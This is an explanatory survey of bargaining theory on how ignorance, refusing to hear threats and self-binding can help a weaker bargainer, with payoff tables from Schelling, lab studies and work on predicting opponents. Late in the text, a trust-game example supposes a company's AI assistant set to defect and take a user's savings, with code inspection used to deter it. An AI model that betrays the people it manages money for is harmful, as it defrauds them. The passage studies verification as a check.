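# Strategic Ignorance and Self-Binding as Defenses of a Less Capable Bargainer

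## How can ignorance or tied hands help the weaker side in a bargain?

Strategic ignorance is choosing not to learn something, or not to receive messages, because knowing would weaken one's position. Self-binding, which economists usually call commitment, is removing one's own later options in advance or making them too damaging to use. Since the 1950s, bargaining theorists have argued that either of these apparent handicaps can win a bargain, even for a party that reasons poorly or knows little and faces one that reasons well and knows a great deal.

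The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the argument its standard form in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He had joined the Marshall Plan in 1948 and later reviewed foreign-aid proposals for the White House. The historian Philippe Fontaine showed in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (2024) that the essay grew out of aid negotiations between friendly governments, although readers now tend to associate it with nuclear strategy.

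### Why the price depends on expectations

Schelling studies the part of bargaining where more for one side means less for the other, and leaves aside the part where both sides look for ways to gain together. For example, a buyer might be willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house that the seller would sell for as little as $14,000. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still rather deal than walk away. Both would prefer any price between the two to no deal, but the reservation prices alone don't determine which price they will agree on.

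Suppose the seller asks $19,000, and the buyer knows she would take $18,000 rather than lose the sale. If he offers $15,000, she knows he would pay $16,000 rather than lose the house. At any price they discuss, at least one of them would have accepted a worse price to get a deal, so a party that concedes does so because it expects the other to stand firm. When one bargainer is visibly free to retreat, the other has a reason to wait. In Schelling's words, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate." If one side plainly cannot move, the other gains nothing by waiting for a concession.

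### The house and the bet

The $20,000 house is Schelling's example, with the seller's $14,000 figure added here to complete the arithmetic. The buyer wants to persuade the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000. This is false at first, and therefore hard to prove. In Schelling's solution, the buyer makes it true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He then shows the seller the contract.

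| Outcome | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Buys at $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| Buys at $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 |

Before the bet, the buyer would have reluctantly paid $17,000, because he would still have gained $3,000. After the bet, the same purchase would leave him $2,000 worse off, so he does better to walk away. The seller can work this out as easily as he can. She must now choose between selling for $16,000, which is $2,000 more than her minimum, and not selling at all, so she will sell unless she would rather keep the house out of spite.

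To keep the price at $16,000, the buyer must stake at least $4,000, his whole gain at that price. Had he staked only $3,000, he would still have come out ahead paying $16,500, and the seller could have held out for anything just short of $17,000. If the tactic works, he never pays the forfeit, so the bet is better than making his claim true by moving his business away from the neighborhood until the house really was worth only $16,000 to him. If he did that, he would gain nothing by buying the house at that price.

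The bet can also prevent a sale that a freer buyer would have made. If the seller's minimum had been $17,000, the buyer and seller would have lost $3,000 in gains to share. The seller may also try to pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet, a weakness Schelling noted himself.

### Chicken

Game theorists often study the same problem in a smaller setting, such as the game of Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other on a narrow road, and each can yield or go straight. In *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, the political scientist Steven Brams (2001) ranks the outcomes for each driver from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell below belongs to the first driver.

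| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the action that gives that player the most, given what the other does. The best response to a driver who yields is to go straight, which gives 4 instead of 3. The best response to a driver who goes straight is to yield, which gives 2 instead of 1. An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. So the two outcomes in which exactly one driver yields are equilibria. The outcome in which both yield is not one, because either driver could do better by going straight.

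In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If we treat the ranks as payoff amounts, each driver goes straight half the time, they crash in a quarter of their meetings, and each gets an average payoff of 2.5.

The table is symmetric, so it doesn't determine which driver should yield, but commitment settles the matter. Suppose the first driver rips off the steering wheel in full view of the second. This removes the top row of the table. The second driver now gets 2 by yielding and 1 by not yielding, and so yields. Purely by giving up an option, the first driver gets 4 instead of the 3 each would have had if both had yielded. The second driver's payoff drops from 3 to 2. This is a first-mover advantage, the gain from fixing one's action first and letting the other side adapt to it.

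Announcing "I will go straight" achieves much less. A driver who still has a steering wheel will prefer to yield if they see that the other won't, and both drivers know this beforehand. The announcement is therefore not credible, meaning the other driver has no reason to believe it. Reinhard Selten, a German game theorist, later formalized this test. His refinement of equilibrium rules out strategies that rely on threats nobody would carry out when the time came. Schelling's analysis of commitment inspired that work, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to Schelling's Nobel prize.

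In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Roger Myerson (2009) credits Schelling with helping to change the direction of game theory. The 1956 essay became the second chapter of Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. At that time, most game theorists worked with models that recorded only how much each group of players could secure by cooperating. Those models leave out who moves first, who knows what, and how players make promises and threats credible. Schelling's examples depend on these details. Selten and John Harsanyi, who developed much of the later theory of games with several stages and with private information, both wrote that Schelling had been the first to point out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

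### Not yielding, not knowing, not hearing

The bet and the missing steering wheel both work by taking away the power to yield. A buyer whose employer has authorized him to pay at most $16,000 is in the same position, provided he cannot reach the employer before the deal closes.

An ignorant party, unlike one with tied hands, keeps all its options but lacks the knowledge that would make yielding the sensible choice. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Cole Wittbrodt, 2025) gives an exact example. A proposer and a respondent have a fixed number of rounds to agree on one of two plans. The proposer prefers one plan and the respondent the other, and both get nothing if time runs out. In each round the proposer offers a plan and the respondent accepts or refuses.

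A respondent who knows which round he is in has no bargaining power. In the last round he will accept any plan that is better for him than no deal, so the proposer can keep offering the plan she prefers until then. He foresees this and accepts her plan at once. If he cannot tell which round he is in, he may refuse her plan even in the last round, because he may reasonably think there is still time to get a better one. Since the proposer knows this, she may have to offer the plan he prefers to save the deal. If he is patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which she offers it from the start.

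In Wittbrodt's result, ignorance makes the better outcome possible but does not guarantee it. There is still an equilibrium in which the respondent gives in immediately. There is also one in which both sides randomize. The proposer presses her own plan until the last round, where she sometimes gives way, and the respondent sometimes accepts her plan. In that equilibrium, the chance of a deal in the first round equals the proposer's payoff from the respondent's plan divided by her payoff from her own. If the respondent's plan is worth 1 to her and her own is worth 3, they settle in the first round only a third of the time, and sometimes they never settle. The respondent's power comes from this risk of breakdown, which both sides bear.

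Being unreachable can also protect a party. It might well give in to a threat if it heard one, but a counterpart who knows the threat won't arrive has no reason to make it. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper who cannot get word to the victim's family cannot expect a ransom.

### What a commitment needs in order to work

These tactics help only if the binding is real. The Royal Swedish Academy notes that a commitment will not win large concessions if its maker can easily reverse it. In a game of chicken, a driver who suspects that the other can reattach a discarded steering wheel will keep driving. Schelling thought genuine ignorance or obstinacy better than the feigned kind because it is more convincing.

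The other side must also see and understand the binding. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window gains nothing if the other driver can't see it, and may be killed. In the house example, a secret bet would be worse than none, because the buyer would still lose money by paying more than $16,000, while the seller, unaware of the bet, would hold out for $18,000.

A commitment must also reach the other side before that side commits itself. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, where each offer binds its writer on signature but reaches the other only when the post arrives. If the buyer signs at $16,000 while the seller is signing at $19,000, there is no sale. The same holds for ignorance and silence. Before the threatener commits, the threatened party has to show that it cannot hear the threat or will not believe it. Schelling writes that it does no good to be out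 of town when the messenger arrives if the sender is already bound to the threat.

Few bargainers can meet all these requirements whenever they like. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and concluded that who can commit, and how firmly, depends mostly on particular institutions. For example, bets are enforceable only in some places. An elected government can let public opinion tie its hands, which a dictatorship may find difficult.

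### Less capable, and easier to predict

"Weakness" in this literature can mean several things, including a lack of resources and a lack of understanding. Schelling's examples include a government that cannot collect taxes, and so receives aid that a stronger government would not get, and an adversary too unintelligent to understand a threat. From here on, a less capable bargainer is one that is worse than its counterpart at reasoning, predicting the other side or informing itself, regardless of wealth. A rich widower bargaining with a skilled salesman may be the less capable party.

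Such a gap in capability can make stubbornness easier to believe. Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a man who truly is, and that someone who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. But choosing a good commitment takes knowledge. The buyer had to guess that the seller would go as low as $16,000. A buyer who guessed worse might have bound himself to pay no more than $13,000 and lost the house, even though a sale would have given him and the seller $6,000 of gain to divide.

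A more serious difficulty is that the counterpart may be good at predicting people. In Schelling's essay, the other side judges a commitment from outward evidence such as a contract, a reputation or bloodshot eyes. A counterpart with a good model of the bargainer can estimate directly what he will do. Tools for this are improving. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a language model built to predict how people behave in new experiments. Its developers tuned it on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

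Current AI systems can also reason about these tactics. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models reasoned explicitly about commitment in most of their games (85% for Anthropic's Claude, 71% for Google's Gemini and 62% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2). These figures measure how often the idea came up, but they don't show that the models would use it well against a person.

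A buyer who only acts stubborn is vulnerable to a seller who predicts well. If he would in fact pay $18,000 when pressed, a seller who foresees this will press him. If she foresees that he is about to make the bet, she can commit herself first. Once he has made the bet, however, her ability to predict him may help him, because she can see that he is bound by it. Theory does not settle in general whether being predictable helps or hurts the buyer. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves that when one player can run a model of the other before acting, this ability can benefit either player at the other's expense, and in some games it leaves both worse off.

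## When does refusing information or refusing to hear threats pay?

For someone who decides alone, free information may be useless, but on average it does no harm. Suppose a farmer can sell her harvest today for $50,000 or wait a month, when it will bring either $80,000 or $30,000 with equal probability. Without a forecast, her best choice is to wait, which yields $55,000 on average. With a perfect forecast, she waits only if the harvest will bring $80,000 and otherwise sells today, which yields $65,000 on average. She can ignore a forecast too vague to change her decision and still average $55,000.

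This reasoning assumes her options are fixed. In a bargain they may not be, because a counterpart who knows what she knows can adjust its behavior.

### Choosing not to look

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, studied a simple bargain of this kind. A first mover demands some part of 100 points, and a second mover then makes a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets the amount demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

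A second mover who sees a demand for 90 can have 10 or nothing, so he takes 10. The first mover foresees this, so she has no reason to stop at 90. If both players care only about their own points, she demands 99 or 100 and he gets at most 1.

Now suppose he can choose in advance, in front of her, not to look at her demand. She can no longer push him down to 10 by asking for 90, because he won't know that she has done it. He will ask for whatever he expects her to leave, and she has to guess what that is, just as if they were making their demands at the same time.

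Every division of the full 100 points is then an equilibrium. If she expects him to demand 50, her best response is to demand 50, and if she expects him to demand 10, her best response is to demand 90. So the 90–10 split remains possible, but she can no longer force it on him. Some other equilibria waste points. In one, both players demand 100 and get nothing. In another, each demands 40 with probability two-thirds and 60 with probability one-third. Each averages 40 points, and one time in nine they both demand 60 and get nothing.

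Poulsen and Roos assume that players who cannot see each other's demands will settle on 50–50, the obvious meeting point. On that assumption, refusing to look at the first mover's demand raises the second mover's share from at most 1 point to 50. Even a pessimistic second mover has little reason to look, since he loses nothing by refusing as long as he expects to get at least 1 point.

Refusing to see the first mover's demand helps the second mover only if she knows he has refused. If he refuses in secret, his choice cannot affect her demand, and whatever she has demanded, he does at least as well by looking. She can work that out, so she demands nearly everything, confident that he will see her demand and adjust to it.

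### What players did in the laboratory

Poulsen and Roos ran the game with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen, divided among several versions. Each person played 15 rounds in the same role, with a randomly chosen partner each round. When the first mover could see whether the second mover had chosen to look, the share of second movers who refused rose from under 40% at the start to over 85% toward the end. When the first mover could not see this, the share settled at around 10%. Both patterns fit the theory. The table gives averages over all rounds.

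| Second mover's situation | First mover's demand | Second mover's demand | First mover's earnings | Second mover's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sees the demand | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| Openly refuses to look | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Could openly refuse, but looks | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Secretly refuses to look | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |

Nearly 90% of first movers who saw the second mover refuse to look at the demand asked for exactly 50, an equal split. But second movers who always saw the demand did much better than the 1 point that theory predicts, because many of them punished greedy demands even though they lost points by doing so. Most first movers they faced asked for less than 80. When one did ask for 80, 70% of these second movers demanded more than the remaining 20, so both players got nothing.

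Open refusal therefore earned a second mover about 12 points more than always seeing the demand. Only about 3 of those points came out of the first mover's earnings, and the other 9 came from bargains that would otherwise have failed. Secret refusal hurt second movers, because first movers still asked for about 60 while second movers, without seeing that demand, asked for about 49.

Second movers also needed practice. They became more likely to refuse after refusing had paid them well, and someone who meets such a bargain only once cannot learn this way. Some evidence suggests that people can see the point of refusing in other games too. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, let pairs of subjects choose whether to learn, for free, which of two games they were about to play, and told each player what the other had chosen. Subjects recognized that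 giving up the information can make the other player more cooperative.

### Proposers who gain by not knowing

A bargainer can also avoid learning what a deal would mean for the other side. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested this with 592 participants at the University of Cologne, each of whom played once. A proposer offered one of two options, and a responder either accepted it or rejected it, which left both with nothing. Option A always paid the proposer more. In one case, it was also the better option for the responder. In the other, it paid the proposer €6 and the responder €1, while option B would have paid them almost equally. Chance determined which case applied, and the responder always knew which it was.

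When option A was lopsided and the proposer knew it, 9 of 16 proposers offered it anyway, and 11 of 16 responders (69%) were willing to accept it. When the experimenters hid this from the proposers, 15 of 16 offered it and 15 of 16 responders (94%) were willing to accept it. With so few responders, the difference in acceptance is only weak evidence (one-sided p = 0.077).

Ignorance helped these proposers because responders did not blame them for a bad offer made unknowingly. It would not have helped against a responder who cared only about money, who would have accepted in both cases because €1 is better than nothing.

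Responders were less forgiving when the proposer had chosen to be ignorant. In a version where proposers could openly decide whether to find out, 40% of responders accepted the lopsided option from a proposer who knew, and 58% from one who had chosen not to know. The 58% comes from 12 responders, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In another version, half of all attempts to find out failed, so an ignorant proposer might have tried to find out. Responders then accepted the lopsided option from ignorant proposers 68% of the time, still well below the 94% for proposers who had no choice.

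Ignorance can also help a proposer who faces a suspicious responder who cares only about her own payoff. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately sees several workable policies and puts one forward. The responder can approve it or keep things as they are, but she may be unable to judge it. The main example has eight policies. Each has a value x, drawn at random with an average of 1, and gives the proposer x and the responder 2 − x. A policy picked at random is therefore good for both on average, but any policy with x above 2 leaves the responder worse off. She has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal.

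If the proposer picks the policy, she has to ask why he picked that one. If she trusted him, he would choose harmful policies often enough to make her trust a mistake. In the only equilibrium, he proposes something good for both of them about 84% of the time, but she approves only about 17% of the proposals she can't evaluate. His average payoff is 0.58 and hers is 0.10.

If the policy were picked at random instead, a responder unable to evaluate it would always approve. The averages would rise to 0.90 for the proposer and 1.03 for the responder. The proposer can get the same result by committing not to learn what any policy is worth, because the responder then has no reason to be suspicious of his choice.

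Ali and colleagues prove that the proposer gains from staying ignorant only if the responder is unlikely enough to be able to evaluate the proposal. If she can usually check, he does better to look and choose. There must also be enough policies for his choice to make her suspicious, which means at least four in the example. He would do better still, averaging 1.47, if he could commit to proposing a policy that benefits both whenever one exists, but she would usually be unable to check that he had kept his word.

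In this model, the responder's ignorance does not help her. Up to a point, both sides gain when she becomes more likely to understand the proposal.

### How much should a buyer learn?

A buyer who faces a monopolist may do best to have only partial information about a product. *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) models a buyer who is unsure what a product is worth to her. She receives some information about it, and the seller names a take-it-or-leave-it price. He knows how good her information is but not what she has learned. In the worked example, the product is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1 to her, and it is worth nothing to him.

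If she learns nothing, she will pay up to the average value, 0.5, so he charges that. If she learns the exact value, she buys at price p with probability 1 − p, so he earns p(1 − p) on average. He earns the most by charging 0.5, and he then sells half the time. The table compares these two cases with the case where the buyer has the information that is best for her.

| What the buyer learns | Price | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
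|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The exact value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| A well-chosen estimate | about 0.2 | 1 | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |

The well-chosen estimate falls between about 0.2 and 0.87, and the chance that it is at least p is about 0.2 divided by p. A seller who charges 0.4 therefore sells half the time, and one who charges 0.8 sells a quarter of the time. Both earn 0.2 on average, the same as if they charged 0.2 and always sold. Since a higher price gains the seller nothing, he is willing to charge 0.2, and he does so in the equilibrium Roesler and Szentes describe.

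The buyer buys every time, even in the roughly one-fifth of cases where the product is worth less to her than she pays. The estimate is valuable to her only because it keeps the price down, since she never uses it to decide whether to buy.

This works only if the seller can see how much the buyer has learned. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) examines a buyer who learns privately, at a small cost. If she expected a price of 0.2, she would buy without learning. But a seller who expected her to know nothing would charge 0.5. She will pay to learn only if she expects a price high enough that she might refuse it.

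As the cost of learning falls toward zero, the price in this example approaches about 0.715 and the buyer's average gain shrinks to about 0.04, less than a third of what she would get if she knew the exact value. Her estimate has the same probability distribution as in the favorable case, so the same ignorance can be worth 0.3 or 0.04 to her, depending on whether the seller can observe her choice of information.

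### Losing track of the deadline

The respondent in Wittbrodt's model can refuse a last-minute ultimatum because he cannot tell which round he is in. Wittbrodt proves that in equilibrium he behaves exactly like someone who fixes a single probability of accepting the proposer's plan before the talks and uses it in every round. A committee that knows how much time is left can therefore be in the same position, if its standing instructions list the proposals it may accept but do not mention the deadline.

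The price of this power is that some deals fail. Suppose there are two rounds, waiting costs nothing, and each side values its own plan at 3 and the other's at 1. If the respondent could keep track of time, the proposer would get 3 and he would get 1. In the equilibrium where both sides randomize, he instead accepts her plan a third of the time whenever she offers it. She offers it in the first round, and in the second she presses it again with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives way. The results are as follows:

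- They agree in the first round 33% of the time.
- They agree in the second round 40% of the time.
- They never agree 27% of the time.

His average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.27, while hers drops from 3 to about 1.67. He gains much less than she loses, because more than a quarter of the time they both end up with nothing. The risk of failure shrinks toward zero with more rounds, since he will probably have accepted her plan before the deadline, but it grows when the players are more patient.

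The respondent's advantage also depends on the proposer having only two plans to offer. Wittbrodt examines a two-round version in which the proposer offers the respondent a share of a sum of money and delay is costly. If her offers do not depend on earlier events in the talks, she offers him nothing and he accepts immediately. He would take slightly less now than whatever share he hopes to get in the second round, so she never has to make the large concession that gave him his power when she had only two plans. Losing track of time is therefore a better defense in a dispute over which of two sites to build on than in one over a price.

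### Threats that do not arrive

Schelling distinguishes two kinds of statement that people call threats. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does may only be describing what it would do anyway. The competitor gains by hearing this, because the firm would respond to a cut whether or not the competitor had heard the warning. Other threats are to do something that would also hurt the threatener, such as ramming a car that won't give way. The threatener never wants to carry out the act, and binds himself to it only because he expects the threat to work.

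A person can prevent this second kind by being impossible to reach, like the family that the kidnapper cannot contact. Schelling also mentions a racketeer who cannot sell protection because his customer is never at home. Suppose the racketeer wants $500 and threatens to wreck a shop, which would cost the shopkeeper $2,000 and the racketeer $100 in trouble and risk. The shopkeeper will pay if he hears the threat and believes it. If the racketeer knows beforehand that he can't communicate the threat, he leaves the shop alone, because binding himself to it would lose him $100 and gain him nothing.

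If the shopkeeper leaves town after the racketeer has bound himself to carry out his threat, both get their worst outcome. The racketeer receives no money and wrecks the shop, and the shopkeeper loses $2,000 instead of $500.

Someone who fears a threat can also destroy the channel through which it would come. Schelling notes that this can work even if the motive is obvious, since the threatener still can't get his message through. Some institutions routinely make threats harder to deliver. If a police force rotates its officers, or pairs them at random, a criminal has trouble knowing whom to threaten or bribe. Trade negotiators whose instructions cover only tariffs on cheese and cars can refuse even to discuss a threat about some other tariff. In public negotiations, people can't easily make threats that would disgrace them.

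Disbelief also has to come before the racketeer binds himself to his threat, and it is riskier. If he doubts that the disbelief is real, he may bind himself anyway, and both will lose.

Schelling considers it even better to act before anyone can make the threat. For example, a police officer can write a car's license number on a numbered ticket that he cannot erase before he speaks to the driver. The driver then can't prevent the ticket by threatening him.

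### What the refuser gives up

A person who closes every channel also misses warnings and good offers. The shopkeeper who is never at home will not hear that the building next door is on fire. The effect of ignorance also depends on what the bargainer doesn't know. In the demand game, bargainers benefited from not knowing the other side's move, but not knowing how much there is to share can leave them open to exploitation. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite an experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in which negotiators made lower offers when they knew that the other side had not been told how much money was at stake.

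Hearing only some information is risky if the counterpart chooses which information that is. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a cautious player who judges each option by its worst possible result. In their simplest example, she goes left or right and a second player then chooses how the game ends. Going left could give her 0 or 2, and going right could give her 1 or 3. She goes right because the worst result there is better. The second player then picks the ending he prefers, which gives her 3 and him 2.

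He can do better by committing himself, before she moves, to choose the ending worth 2 to her if she goes left, and truthfully telling her so. Going left now guarantees her 2, while going right still guarantees only 1, so she goes left. Although the commitment raises her guaranteed payoff, she gets 2 instead of 3, and he gets 3 instead of 2.

She would have kept her 3 if she had refused to listen, or if she had known his preferences well enough to predict his choice on both sides. She did worst when she knew one fact that he had picked for her. The buyer who faces the monopolist also has partial information, but she does well because it is designed to serve her interests.

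The second player cannot always do this. If the 0 and the 2 trade places, the ending he commits himself to is worth 0 to her, so the news gives her no reason to go left. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that when each player makes n two-way choices, he needs at most n true disclosures to bring about any outcome that such disclosures can reach. If each makes ten choices, he needs at most ten disclosures, though the game has more than a million possible endings.

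## Does being accurately predicted help or hurt a bargainer who is truly committed?

A bargainer can often choose what it learns but has less control over what its counterpart learns about it. Accurate prediction can help or hurt a truly committed bargainer, depending on the game. It helps the driver in Chicken who will not yield, but it can never help the player being predicted in a zero-sum game.

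### The paradox of omniscience

Suppose a driver in Chicken knows that her opponent can foresee exactly what she will do. She should go straight, because he will foresee this and yield rather than crash. She then gets a payoff of 4 and he gets 2, so the driver with perfect foresight does worse. She doesn't need to rip off her steering wheel, as long as she will not change her mind.

Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of his 1983 book about games between people and superior beings. He found the paradox in Chicken and five others of the 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In all six, the ordinary player can secure her best outcome because the other player foresees her choice and she knows it. In two more games, his foresight prevents them from reaching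 an outcome both would prefer.

The same problem has come up in research on how AI systems should make decisions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a demand game like Poulsen and Roos's between a person and a perfect predictor. Each writes down a whole number of dollars, and both get nothing if the numbers add up to more than $10. The person writes 9, trusting the predictor to foresee this and write 1. The predictor is in the same position as a second mover who cannot avoid seeing the first mover's demand.

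The prediction does not have to be perfect. Suppose the predictor foresees the 9 with probability p and otherwise writes 5. Writing 9 earns the person 9p dollars on average, while an even split would earn $5, so writing 9 is better whenever p is above 5/9, or about 56%. An online discussion, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, analyzes a version with numbers from 0 to 3, where any accuracy above 50% is enough.

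Brams's way out is to change the rules. In his theory of moves, the drivers' first choices only set a starting point. They can then switch in turn, and each looks ahead to where the switching will end. Suppose both have yielded, so each has 3, and she is tempted to go straight and get 4:

- If she goes straight, he has 2.
- He can answer by going straight too, which puts both of them at 1.
- She would then rather yield, which gives her 2 and him 4, and he stops there.

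She can foresee that trying to get 4 would leave her with 2, so she doesn't try. He reasons the same way, and both keep 3.

This solution works only if the players can leave the worst outcome after entering it, and if she can still change course. Two governments that have mobilized their armies may be able to leave it, but two drivers who have crashed cannot. If she is truly committed, his answer leaves both of them at 1 for good, so he does better to let her have her 4. Even where players can move freely, the theory does not always help. The second edition of *Superior Beings If They Exist, How Would We Know?* (Brams, 2007) keeps a section on a second paradox of omniscience that moves may not resolve.

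In *Game theory and omniscience*, the philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023) rejects Brams's solution for games in normal form, where each player chooses a strategy, and argues that the paradox has no resolution there. He also argues that omniscience is not the only divine property that can be a handicap. Jordan's conclusion about the paradox applies to a bargainer who is truly committed, because Brams's solution depends on a driver who can still turn the wheel.

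### When prediction is optional

The omniscient driver cannot help knowing what the other driver will do. Kovařík and colleagues study a player who can choose whether to give up some of his payoff to learn the other's action before acting. They call this simulation, because a player who has the other's source code could run it to see what the other will do. In their model, a player who simulates then plays a best response to the action he has learned.

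Their Commitment Game shows how the ability to predict an opponent can hurt the player who has it. The row player may be able to predict the column player. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | **Column player chooses L** | **Column player chooses R** |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player chooses U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row player chooses D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player gets 1 more from L than from R whatever the row player does. So without prediction, she chooses L, he responds with D, and they get 2 and 1.

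Now suppose he always predicts her choice. If she chooses L, he plays D and she gets 1. If she chooses R, he plays U and she gets 2. She therefore commits to R. His payoff falls from 2 to 1, and hers rises from 1 to 2.

If prediction is optional, he may be able to avoid this. When he expects her to choose L, he would learn nothing by predicting her choice, so he plays D without doing so. She expects this and chooses L, because R would give her 0 instead of 1. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the old equilibrium survives even if prediction takes no effort. It disappears only if someone pays him to predict, since he would then do it even with nothing to learn.

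The old equilibrium is fragile when he gives up nothing by predicting her choice. If there is any chance that she will choose R by mistake, he does better to predict, and once he is predicting, she prefers R.

When predicting reduces his payoff by a moderate amount, there is also an equilibrium in which he sometimes predicts but gains nothing overall from it. Suppose the reduction is 0.2. He predicts half the time and plays U without predicting the other half, while she chooses R 90% of the time and L 10%. She averages 2 and he averages 0.9, less than half of what he would get if he were known to be unable to predict. He cannot do better given how she plays, because always playing U would also earn him 0.9 and always playing D would earn him only 0.2.

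### When commitment is worthless, and when prediction builds trust

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in such games the option to predict never makes the predictor worse off or the other player better off. For example, suppose she picks a number from 1 to 10 and he, the predictor, tries to guess it. He wins $1 from her if he is right and pays her $1 if he is wrong. He loses an average of 80 cents a round without prediction, but wins $1 every time if he can predict her for free. Committing to a number would not help her, because there is no number she would want him to know.

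When two people haggle over the price of a house, each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, but both lose if there is no sale. So a buyer who has made a binding bet that he won't pay above a certain price can benefit when the seller predicts him accurately.

Prediction can help both sides when one of them needs to make a believable promise. In Kovařík and colleagues' trust game, a company called Bobble offers Alice an AI assistant to manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without prediction, Alice expects Bobble to cheat her, so she declines the offer and neither gains anything.

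Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the assistant will do. In the new equilibrium, Alice tests the assistant five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing. Bobble makes it defect 7% of the time. A defection earns Bobble $150,000 only if Alice hasn't tested, which happens one time in six, so it earns $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. Compared with walking away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

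If the test cost only $1,000, Alice would still run it five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cheating and cooperating. But Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. A cheap test therefore makes trust possible, but it doesn't guarantee it, because the equilibrium in which Alice walks away without testing would still exist.

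Prediction can also destroy a partnership that depends on a secret. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that is worth 100 to each. One of them protects her profit with a random four-letter password. If her partner guesses it, he can steal her money, which leaves him with 200 and her with −10. If he guesses wrong, he goes to jail and gets −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, he won't try. But if he can easily predict her password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to join him, so each loses the 100 from the business.

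In a game with several equilibria, the effect of prediction depends on which one the players would otherwise have reached. In Chicken, a player who always predicts gets 2. He loses by predicting if the other driver would otherwise have yielded to him, or if both would have chosen at random and averaged 2.5. Suppose instead that two friends want to meet but prefer different cafés. Each gets 2 at their own favorite, 1 at the other's and 0 if they miss each other. If both choose at random with equilibrium probabilities, each averages only two-thirds. A friend who always predicts ends up at the other's café and gets 1, so he does better than he would if both chose at random.

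### Predicting the odds and predicting the move

The cases so far assume that the predictor learns the other player's exact move, even when that player picks it at random. This assumption may be too strong. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) call this ability pure-strategy simulation and distinguish it from mixed-strategy simulation, where the predictor learns only the probability of each of the other player's moves.

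Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference between predicting a player's actual move and predicting only the odds of each move. Suppose Bob sends a robot that uses a random number generator to play each move a third of the time. Alice wins every game if she can predict the actual move, but gains no advantage if she can predict only the odds. If Bob instead chooses at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, either kind of prediction lets Alice win, because the robot she examines always plays the same move. Randomness therefore protects Bob only if the random choice comes after the stage Alice can inspect.

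That protection can undermine a promise. In the 2024 version of the trust game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000. His robot can cooperate, which earns each of them $20,000, or steal the money. If Alice can see only the odds that the robot will cooperate, Bob has no reason to send one that always does, because she would still trust one that cooperates 99% of the time. Her expected gain from trusting is positive as long as the robot cooperates more than five-sixths of the time, or about 83%.

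Alice can't credibly insist on a rate high enough to cover the $2,000 that the prediction costs her. Once she has paid, the money is gone whatever she does, so she will trust any robot with a rate above 83%. Bob can therefore lower his robot's rate to that threshold. Alice foresees that a prediction would never pay for itself, so she doesn't buy one. Without it Bob would steal the money, so she walks away.

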